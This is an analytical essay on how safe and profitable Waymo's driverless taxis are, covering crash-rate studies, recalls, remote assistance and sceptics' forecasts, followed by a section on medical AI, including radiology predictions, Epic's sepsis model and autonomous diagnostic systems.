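The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US car insurers fund, did its own analysis of the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and others had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the method. The researchers removed duplicates, incidents in which the software was not driving and events that were not really crashes. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. They assumed that someone would have reported a crash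 if an airbag went off, but not if a person complained of pain and then left the scene.

Only 22% of the 736 remaining crashes passed this test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver. Over about 50 million driverless miles, that is a crash rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places and years. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

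| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS's study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 270 million | About 50 million |
| Period | Up to June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Who decided which crashes to count | Waymo | IIHS |
| Source of the mileage | Waymo | Waymo |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 81% |
| Reduction in crashes a person would report to the police | – | 68% |

Waymo's 68% reduction in crashes relative to human drivers depends on the researchers' judgment of which crashes people would report. They counted 64 Waymo crashes, while human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. If they had counted 128, the reduction would have been only 36%.

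IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means little, because Waymo began operating there only in 2024, on a limited scale. If its cars had driven half a million miles there, human drivers would have had perhaps two reportable crashes over the same distance, so one extra Waymo crash would change the result by about 50 percentage points. The San Francisco result deserves more attention, since it comes from a much larger service on difficult streets.

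### Objections to the safety figures

Critics object to the human benchmark used to judge robotaxis. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, and it has to include an estimate of unreported crashes, because about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes never reach the police, according to IIHS. The benchmark also changes with where the cars drive. The human rate implied by Waymo's latest numbers is about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.8 in its study of the first 7.1 million miles.

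The table shows how much the 82% would change if Waymo had chosen a benchmark less favourable to its cars.

| Change to the human benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Use the older rate of 2.8 per million miles | 76% |
| Remove 30% of human crashes, for drunk drivers | 74% |
| Remove a third of human crashes, as unreported | 73% |
| Remove both the 30% and the third | 61% |

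The 30% figure is too high because it is the share of US road deaths that involve a drunk driver, and alcohol plays a part in a smaller share of less serious crashes. The choice of benchmark changes the size of the reduction, but no reasonable choice eliminates it. The choice matters more in San Francisco, where IIHS found a smaller gap.

A single crash can raise the same problem. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA (2026) reported that the child had minor injuries and opened an investigation. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 miles an hour to about 6 before the impact, and Mawakana argued that a human driver would have done worse. That may be true of a driver who was already going 17 when the child appeared, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly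 because other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars were nearby.

Another objection is that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped. The comparison partly accounts for this by using human drivers in the same areas, so it fairly tests whether the cars are safer there. It cannot show how they would do on unmapped rural roads at night.

The data also come largely from Waymo, or from work it did with partners such as the insurer Swiss Re. Quartz reports that the research has been peer reviewed but that critics want more independent evaluations. The IIHS study partly addresses this, since its researchers sorted the crash reports themselves, but they still had to use Waymo's mileage. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the reduction would still be 80% instead of 82%. The reduction would disappear only if Waymo had driven less than a fifth of the distance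 it claims.

There are still too few deaths to compare, as there were when Waymo's injury results first became statistically significant. IIHS is also worried about the next few years. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and IIHS president David Harkey said the data system was not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

These figures exclude incidents in which a car breaks the law or enters a dangerous place without hitting anything. Regulators have acted against Waymo mostly over such incidents.

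### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for these buses and then driving past them.

A software update that Waymo released in August 2025 caused the problem. Waymo had long programmed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and the update changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to Waymo's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car waiting for a school bus could now determine that it was blocking the bus and move off to clear the way. The rule and the update each made sense, but together they produced a new failure that testing had not caught.

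Waymo recorded the first case on 22 September, decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions caused by the fault. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses since the start of the school year. In one case, a student was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place, although some of those cars may not have received the update yet. Texas officials asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo refused, saying its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

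Mawakana said in February 2026 that the update was not a total fix, because every situation with a bus is different. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

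That reply is better evidence than it may seem, because the Austin district had been counting 1.5 violations a week. At that rate, it would have counted about 30 more over the roughly 20 school weeks from March to early November. If the district was still reporting violations, the cars have improved a great deal. But the improvement came months after Waymo considered the problem fixed.

### Floods

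On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed and kept going. KEDT reports that floodwater washed a Waymo off a road in San Antonio.

Waymo narrowed the operating domain the same day, changing its maps and weather rules to keep the cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. In May it recalled all 3,791 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo calls these changes an interim remedy while it worked on a final one. By October it said it had fixed the problem, and it opened the San Antonio service to everyone.

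This is the kind of edge case Koopman warned about, but the car did detect that something was wrong. It responded to possible deep water by proceeding cautiously when it should have stopped.

### Construction zones and the freeway ban

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six of its cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

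All seven cars ran the same software, so they had the same fault. Waymo stopped freeway rides, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated the software by the end of June. The new version was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car when it might be in one. Public freeway rides resumed in late July.

The problem came back within about two months. Waymo later counted eight incidents in closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to CarScoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, highway patrol cars were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco when a Waymo tried to pass them, briefly driving on the shoulder. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the closed-lane incidents.

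On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on any freeway in the state, even for tests. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places that offered them. It continued testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

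Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering the whole fleet. One was for closed freeway lanes, and the other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the car had obeyed the officer, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the repair for manual traffic control by 6 November. At the end of the month, it still had no final fix for closed lanes, and its cars remained off the freeways.

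By ordinary standards these incidents were rare. If Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week, the 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November work out at about one per 2 million miles. Only part of that driving was on freeways, so the rate per freeway mile must be higher. Without a count of how often people drive into closed lanes, nobody can say whether Waymo's cars do so more often than human drivers. But road workers stand in those lanes without protection, so the average harm per error could be very high even if the first 11 caused none.

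Waymo now has to show the department that its cars detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond properly. By the rule of three, it would take 60 million miles of the same mix of driving without an incident to show that an update had cut the incident rate to a tenth of its previous level. The full fleet could drive that far in about 15 weeks, but it cannot match that mix until the freeway ban ends. Waymo will probably have to rely on simulation, staged closures and tests with a person at the wheel.

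The June update did not end the problem, which suggests that "driving into a freeway construction zone" covers many different situations.

### Remote assistants

A Waymo that needs help sends a question to a remote assistant, who replies with information or advice but does not steer. A report by crash investigators on one school-bus incident shows how this can go wrong.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody inside stopped in Austin for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the incident in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt.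 Five human drivers also passed the bus.

The software was right to stop, and the person made the error. An assistant answering questions from a screen in another state may lack information that a driver at the scene would have. The software also allowed a one-word answer to override its reason for stopping.

Waymo's June 2026 fix for construction zones included more ways for remote staff to help a car that had already entered a closed freeway lane.

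The number of cars each assistant serves matters more than the total number of assistants, which the NTSB's report does not give. Suppose each car needs one minute of help an hour. One assistant could then serve about 60 cars, and Waymo's 4,488 cars would need about 75 assistants on duty. If every car needed its own assistant to watch it, Waymo would need 4,488. At $20 an hour, sharing assistants would cost about 33 cents per car per hour, while assigning one to each car would cost $20, as much as a driver. In practice Waymo would need some spare staff, because requests come in bursts when several cars meet the same closed road.

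A Waymo is "driverless" in the sense that nobody drives it, in the car or remotely, and it works unsupervised for nearly all of its miles. But it sometimes relies on a person to make a decision, as it did when it stopped beside the school bus in Austin. Waymo's crash record covers both kinds of driving, so it measures the safety of the software and the remote staff together and cannot show how safe the cars would be without remote help.

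## Were the pessimists about driverless cars wrong?

The best-documented pessimist predicted that driverless taxis would reach a dense city at least seven years later than they did. GM's prediction was too early, but by a smaller margin. So far, pessimists have been right that a robotaxi service would struggle to make money and that no car would soon drive everywhere a person can.

### Dated forecasts

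Rodney Brooks, who tracks the dates optimists have missed, published his own forecasts on 1 January 2018. Most give a "no earlier than" year. The table lists his forecasts about driverless taxis and later claims by other sceptics.

| Date | Forecaster | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 2018 | Brooks | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities: no earlier than 2028 |
| Jan 2018 | Brooks | Driverless taxis with "arbitrary pick and drop off locations" in part of a major US city: no earlier than 2032 |
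| Jan 2018 | Brooks | Driverless taxis on all streets of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York: no earlier than 2035 |
| Jan 2023 | Brooks | Self-driving taxis are "decades away from profitability" |
| Oct 2025 | Andrej Karpathy | "The deployments are pretty minimal"; making them economical is "going to be a slog" |
| Late 2025 | Yarrow Bouchard | Self-driving cars are not solved, "nor are they close to getting solved" |
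| Undated | Kevin Kelly | A third of vehicles on the road truly driverless: not "until 2036, or later" |

The remark about profitability comes from Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions*. Karpathy made his remarks in the interview with Patel, and Bouchard quotes them at length in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*. Bouchard had once been very optimistic about Tesla's approach but had given up on it, while Karpathy still thought it would scale better than Waymo's.

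Sceptics who say that driverless cars are far away can mean at least four different things, and these claims have held up to different degrees.

| Claim | Score in December 2026 | What would change the score |
|---|---|---|
| No driverless service at scale without human-like general intelligence | Failed | Evidence that remote staff make most of the difficult decisions |
| No service safer than human drivers for decades | Failed for injuries, undecided for deaths | Several fatal crashes caused by the cars within a few hundred million miles |
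| No service that pays | Standing | Accounts in which Waymo's fares cover its costs |
| No car that drives anywhere a person can | Standing | A car that its owner can send anywhere, in snow, with nobody inside |

None of the forecasts above says that driving needs general intelligence or that safety would take decades, but both conclusions follow easily from the long-tail argument. Bouchard's essay comes close to the first. It says deep learning "can't solve self-driving cars, at least not yet", and argues that self-driving would already be solved if human-level AI were imminent. Waymo's half a million paid rides a week count against this, unless "at scale" has Karpathy's meaning of a world where people no longer need a licence, a standard Waymo has barely begun to meet.

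Waymo and the insurers' institute IIHS both found that Waymo's cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, but the crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Kelly accepts in The Technium that Waymo is much safer than people. He suspects that without its remote staff the software would be less safe than a human driver, though he adds that nobody knows. His doubt about the software is reasonable, but the claim was about the service, which includes the remote staff.

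Waymo's own people are cautious about a car that can drive anywhere. In June 2025 Dolgov, the co-chief executive, declined to give an interviewer a date for such a car and said the hard part was building confidence that the technology could manage any situation. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, said he did not know whether robotaxis would outdrive people in the US within his lifetime.

Brooks's forecast about 50 cities will probably hold, but by less than he thought. In mid-2026 he called it early, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, because he expected Waymo to double from five cities to ten during the year and did not believe it could then quintuple in 2027. By October Waymo was in 15 metropolitan areas, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026). It had tripled in ten months, and would need to do slightly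 better than that again to reach 50 by the end of 2027. (The count also depends on whether large suburbs such as Mesa, next to Phoenix, are cities in their own right.)

### Does Waymo make money?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not publish separate accounts for Waymo. It reports Waymo with its other ventures in a division called Other Bets, which had $372 million in revenue and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The division lost $5.50 for every dollar of revenue, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). A year earlier the quarterly loss was $1.43 billion, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026), and revenue has since risen by only 8%.

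The division's revenue is a poor guide to Waymo's. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, or about 290,000 a week, so its current half million a week is an increase of around 70%. If Waymo supplied most of the division's revenue, that revenue should have risen far more than 8%, unless fares fell sharply. Brooks put Waymo's annual revenue at about $350 million at the end of 2025, or roughly $20 a ride. At that price, 6.5 million rides in a quarter would bring in about $130 million, a third of the division's total.

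It is also unclear how much of the loss is Waymo's. If it is half, Waymo loses about $160 per ride. But much of that money goes on research, new cities and cars that have not yet earned anything, and a company can outgrow such costs if each extra ride brings in more than it costs to run. Suppose each ride leaves $5 after cleaning, charging, repairs and wear on the car. Waymo would then need about 16 million rides a week to cover half of the division's loss, some 30 times as many as it has. If each ride instead loses money, growth makes the loss bigger. Outsiders can't tell which is true from what Waymo has published.

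Investors think driverless cars will eventually be profitable. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October it took a $5 billion loan, its first debt, from lenders including PIMCO and Blackstone. These deals are evidence only of what investors expect, and they once had high hopes for Cruise too, valuing it at $30 billion.

Bouchard saw Alphabet's search for outside money as a bad sign for Waymo, arguing that a company with $98 billion in cash and short-term investments would be unlikely to sell part of Waymo if the technology were solved and profits were close. That suspicion was reasonable in 2025 but is weaker now, because Alphabet's spending, especially on AI data centres, has exceeded the cash its businesses generate for two quarters in a row. Alphabet therefore has reason to use other people's money even for a project it believes in.

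Waymo had about 2,000 cars in August 2025, though its 2018 deals had covered up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans as well as the Jaguars. Bouchard also takes the fleet's size as a sign that the driving was unsolved, but the cars already had a good safety record, so their cost is the likelier explanation.

Brooks expects profit to depend on how often people have to help the cars, which he says is believed to be "every few miles", though he gives no source. If Waymo's cars needed help every five miles, its 4 million miles a week would produce 800,000 requests. At one minute per request and $20 an hour, the help would cost roughly $270,000 a week, or 53 cents a ride. Even at five minutes per request, it would cost less than $3 a ride, compared with about $10 for a driver.

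Kelly expects Waymo to need another decade and another $25 billion before one person can look after 100,000 cars, and he thinks ordinary people will be able to afford a driverless car only when the ratio is around that level. On the figures above, one person already looks after nearly 60. Raising that to 100,000 would save a taxi service about 50 cents a ride, so if Waymo is losing money, remote assistants are unlikely to be the main reason. The cars and their upkeep probably cost more. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 a time, through an app called Honk, for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

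The claim that no driverless service makes a profit therefore still holds. Brooks's claim in January 2023 that profit is "decades away" is undecided, because it could not be proved right before 2043, though one profitable year would prove it wrong.

### Why the long tail did not stop the robotaxis

The pessimists were right in their main premise, that machine learning struggles with situations it has almost no examples of. Drago Anguelov, who now leads Waymo's AI Foundations team, said in 2021 that this was "still an open research problem". But the pessimists were wrong to conclude that a car must therefore have a person in it. A car can be safe without handling strange situations correctly, because it can avoid the places where they are common, stop when it is unsure, or ask for help.

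Suppose a driverless car meets a situation it cannot handle every five miles, and 999 times out of 1,000 it notices, stops and asks a person what to do. It then fails to notice and drives on once every 5,000 miles. If one in 100 of those failures injures somebody, the car has an injury crash every 500,000 miles. Human drivers had one about every 360,000 miles in the places where Waymo first operated, so the car is safer than they were, even though it still cannot handle any of these situations by itself.

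The numbers are invented, but they show that the main difficulty becomes recognising situations the car can't handle, which any system must do for deferral to work. If the same car notices only 99 strange cases in 100, it has an injury crash every 50,000 miles and is seven times worse than a person. Bouchard concedes that Waymo has largely solved this problem. Its cars rarely crash before they ask for help, so staff can wait for a question instead of watching the road, which the essay calls "an impressive accomplishment".

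They do not always notice in time. In November 2025 a FedEx driver was unloading a pallet outside Brooks's house, on a steep San Francisco street, with a nine-foot load sticking out past the side of the truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past. Each time, Brooks walked toward it to make it back off, because he thought it had not seen the FedEx driver. Eventually it turned around, and he assumes a person told it to. He says any human driver would have understood the situation and found another way.

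Remote help also runs short when many cars need it at once. A power cut on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm first. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests caused delays. Stationary cars blocked junctions, and the company paused its service. If 1,000 cars each ask a question that takes a minute to answer within the same ten minutes, Waymo needs 100 people to answer them. At the rate Brooks gives, about 80 people could serve the whole national fleet on an ordinary day.

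Waymo addressed the problem by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could make more decisions without staff. This reduces the staff's workload somewhat, but it means relying on the software in a situation where Waymo had previously wanted a person to check its decisions.

Bouchard also suspected, without confirmation, that Waymo was tailoring its software to every street and block, which would make expansion beyond a few cities impractical. Waymo added ten metropolitan areas in 2026, so such tailoring is unlikely, at least as a barrier to covering large American cities.

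### Is this the product that people forecast?

Brooks replies that Waymo has delivered something different from what companies promised. He compares it with flying cars, which used to mean vehicles that could both drive and fly and now mean electric helicopters that cannot move along the ground. He says everyone in 2018 was promising cars that drove themselves, but he counts three separate groups of people behind a Waymo: customer agents, staff who can tell the car what to do, and gig workers who shut its doors. He also objects that the public bears part of the burden. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, and he points out that they will be busy with other work after an earthquake.

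This is a good reply to optimists who, like Urmson, promised a car that would go anywhere, or who promised a million private Teslas earning fares. It is a weaker reply to Ford, GM and Waymo, which between 2016 and 2018 promised taxi services, in Ford's case only on streets it had mapped. Waymo now runs such a service, though with remote staff.

The reply also fits poorly with Brooks's own forecasts. His 2018 forecast of a taxi service no earlier than 2032 allows a restricted area and does not mention remote help. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted, but objected that there were people in the loop. Eighteen months later, when he judged his forecast about 50 cities, he decided to count services with remote operators. The 50-city forecast still holds under that rule, but the 2032 forecast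 would be wrong, and he left it open.

He has one objection that does not depend on the role of remote staff. The forecast was about arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, and after two dozen rides in 2025 he complained that Waymo chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him at his house. That seems a small shortfall for a service that gives the public half a million rides a week, though it might matter a great deal to a passenger who cannot walk far.

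A reader who replied to Bouchard's essay proposed a different test, under which a robotaxi service succeeds if many people prefer it to other transport, it is safer and less polluting than what it replaces, and it pays for itself, even with remote help and a limited area. Waymo has the riders and the safety record but has not yet shown that it can pay for itself.

### The freeway ban as evidence

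California's November 2026 ban on Waymo's freeway driving is the best recent evidence for the pessimists, because it came after a rare case recurred that Waymo had tried to fix. The state's motor vehicle department said the latest construction zone incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, told CBS News that his car sped up in a construction zone while police chased it.

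Google's cars could already drive on freeways with an employee watching by 2013, according to Understanding AI, but Waymo did not offer the public driverless freeway rides until November 2025. Freeways were expected to be easier than city streets because they have no cyclists or four-way junctions and few pedestrians. Part of the reason for the delay is probably that the fallbacks that work in a city, such as stopping or asking a remote assistant for help, work badly at freeway speed. A car doing 65 miles an hour covers nearly 1,000 feet in the ten seconds a remote assistant might take to answer, and if it stops in its lane to wait, another vehicle may hit it.

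The ban therefore supports the claim that no driverless car drives everywhere a person can, and it shows that limiting the domain and asking for help have limits too. It could also affect profit. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) notes that losing freeways could change the routes cars take, the length of rides and their cost compared with an Uber or a Lyft. A trip across Los Angeles takes longer on surface streets, so each car can serve fewer passengers a day.

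California's suspension of Cruise's permits in October 2023 is poor evidence that driverless taxis do not work, because the state let Waymo continue its service on ordinary streets. A Los Angeles Times column in January 2024 described sceptics as "initially confounded" by San Francisco's robotaxis and "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered them off the streets. Four months later Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week, and it now gives ten times as many.

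### How many years out was each side?

The two sides can be compared only on the same definition of arrival. The table uses three, from the easiest to the hardest.

| What counts as arrival | Optimist's date | Pessimist's date | What happened | Optimist's error | Pessimist's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public driverless rides in an easy part of one metropolitan area | Waymo: early 2018 | Brooks: no earlier than 2021 | October 2020 | About 2.5 years early | About 3 months late |
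| Driverless taxis between ordinary addresses in part of a dense major city | GM: end of 2019 | Brooks: no earlier than 2032 | 2024, in San Francisco | 4 to 5 years early | At least 7 years late |
| A car that goes nearly everywhere a person would drive | Urmson: late 2019 | Brooks: no earlier than 2035, for every street of two dense districts | Not yet | At least 7 years early | Still open |

Brooks's prediction was almost exactly right for the easiest service and least accurate for the one in a dense city. The figures in the middle row depend on when such a service is considered to have arrived. In June 2022, Cruise got permission to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, though it carried the general public only late at night. If that counts, GM's prediction was only 2.5 years too early and Brooks's was at least 9.5 years too late.

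Brooks's errors are minimums, because he could have written "no earlier than 2032" while expecting 2040. The wording also means that a late arrival can't prove him wrong. He would have been right even if a city-wide service had never come, whereas GM had to name a year and missed it. Brooks thinks his 2018 forecasts were, taken together, a little too optimistic. That is true of his electric-car forecast, but his taxi forecast was too pessimistic.

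The table omits Karpathy and Bouchard because they gave no dates. Karpathy's answer to Patel, "The end is not near yet", would be equally true if the end were ten or fifty years away. The optimists' error in the last row grows by a year every year until a car that goes anywhere arrives. If that happened in 2032, Urmson would have been about 12 years early, a bigger error than Brooks's on San Francisco.

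## Why does most medical AI still work under supervision?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a machine learning conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Hinton called it "completely obvious" that "within 5 years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", but added, "It might be ten years." *Is the Singularity Near*, a web page about MRI, has the fullest record of his remarks. Ten years later, radiologists still sign nearly all reports on scans, and the US has more radiologists than it did in 2016.

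### Radiologists since 2016

The number of radiologists enrolled in Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, rose 17% from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports that Yale researchers, using another source, counted 34,328 in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022. The population grew almost as fast, so the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose only from 11.1 to 11.5 between those years.

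Radiologists' average pay rose 9% to $571,000 in 2025, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*, though only about 177 radiologists answered the survey. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* puts the increase from 2015 to 2025 at 48%, but US prices rose by about a third over that period, so pay grew only about 11% after inflation.

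If US hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and stopped taking radiology trainees in 2017, the supply of new radiologists would have ended in about 2022, because training takes at least five years after medical school. By then about 2.5% of radiologists were leaving the workforce each year, according to the American College of Radiology. At that rate, the country would have lost about a tenth of its radiologists by 2026. Even without such a cut, employers had 7,469 open radiology jobs in May 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

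Hinton has since revised the forecast several times. In 2023 he expected software to match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, according to The New Republic. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnieEurope, *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists*). In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he said he had been "way early". He had pictured all radiologists as like a former student of his who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

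The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that software would read images from his advice about training radiologists, which also depended on the rest of their work. Hinton's clarification makes the prediction easier to defend, but not the advice. The prediction quickly came true on test sets. In 2017 the model CheXNet, trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists.

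### Good test scores, worse results in clinics

Medical AI models often do worse at hospitals that did not supply their training data. According to Works in Progress, accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points. Of the 2024 radiology models whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Test sets also tend to leave out blurred, dark and ambiguous images, which doctors find hard too. One radiologist described a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because both look bright on the image.

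Google found another kind of gap in Thailand, where it introduced software that detects diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can blind people with diabetes. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) had compared the software with human graders on 25,326 images from the country's national screening programme, all of them "gradable", or clear enough to judge.

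For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. The nurses took the photographs, often in rooms that were not dark enough. The software rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images (21%) for low quality. Uploading an image could take more than a minute on a slow connection. One clinic lost its internet connection for two hours and screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

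The software was accurate when it had a usable image. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* found it 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease in 7,651 Thai patients, although a specialist checked every image as a precaution. The earlier test had measured how well the software read photographs, but not how often a busy clinic could supply a usable one.

The sepsis model from Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many US hospitals, had a more basic problem. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early, and the model gives each patient a risk score. Researchers judge such scores by the AUROC, the chance that a patient who develops sepsis scores higher than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on about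 38,000 hospital stays and measured 0.63. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions over 227,091 visits at four US health systems.

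| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC reported by Epic | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| AUROC at the four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, if the alert is set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 did about as well as Epic had claimed, so poor results outside the developer's tests are not inevitable. One likely reason is that each health system tuned the new version on its own past patients. Another is that the first version used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, even though doctors place those orders when they already suspect an infection.

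Even with version 2, at least 74% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37, so a hospital cannot just copy another's setting. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. They made up 30% of Michigan's cases, so at that setting the model would have caught only about 42% of all sepsis there.

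Hundreds of hospitals used the first version of Epic's model anyway, and more than 100 organisations still did in August 2025. They could because a nurse or doctor decides what to do about each alert. This supervision let Epic deploy the model long before anyone had shown that it was reliable, though it raised many false alarms.

### Where software may decide alone

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system that makes a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy in photographs taken by staff at ordinary doctors' offices. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of it on 900 people at ten such offices. Some of the researchers worked for the system's maker, but an independent centre graded the patients' eyes for comparison.

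The system found 173 of the 198 people whose retinopathy was more than mild, and cleared 556 of the 621 others. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of sick people it found) was 87.2% and its specificity (the share of healthy people it cleared) was 90.7%. It gave no result for 33 people, about 4%, because their photographs were too poor. Ten of those 33 had the disease, so withholding a result was worthwhile. More than a third of all participants needed at least one retake.

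An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. Sensitivity dropped partly because ordinary staff took the photographs after four hours of training, and partly because the comparison was stricter, since the independent centre used photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina.

A sensitivity of 87.2% is less than one nine of reliability, which seems low for a system that works unsupervised. It was acceptable mainly because the cases it missed were mostly mild. The system found 37 of the 38 people whose sight was in danger. Retinopathy also usually develops slowly, and doctors recommend a new test every year. If each year's result were independent, the system would miss the same person two years in a row less than 2% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because whatever hid the disease one year may hide it the next.

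Existing care also missed many cases. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations, and in three earlier studies eye specialists caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. If 100 people have the eye disease and half of them see a specialist who catches 73% of cases, only about 37 learn that they have it. If the system screened all 100 during visits to their usual doctor, about 87 would.

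European regulators have allowed AI to work unsupervised on a different task. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit won certification for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it rates them as normal with high confidence. Danish researchers tested it on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients. It classified 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as abnormal, but cleared only 120 of the 429 normal ones. A hospital could therefore have left about 8% of its chest X-rays to the software. Ten of the 130 X-rays it cleared were abnormal, though the share would be lower in a healthier group of patients.

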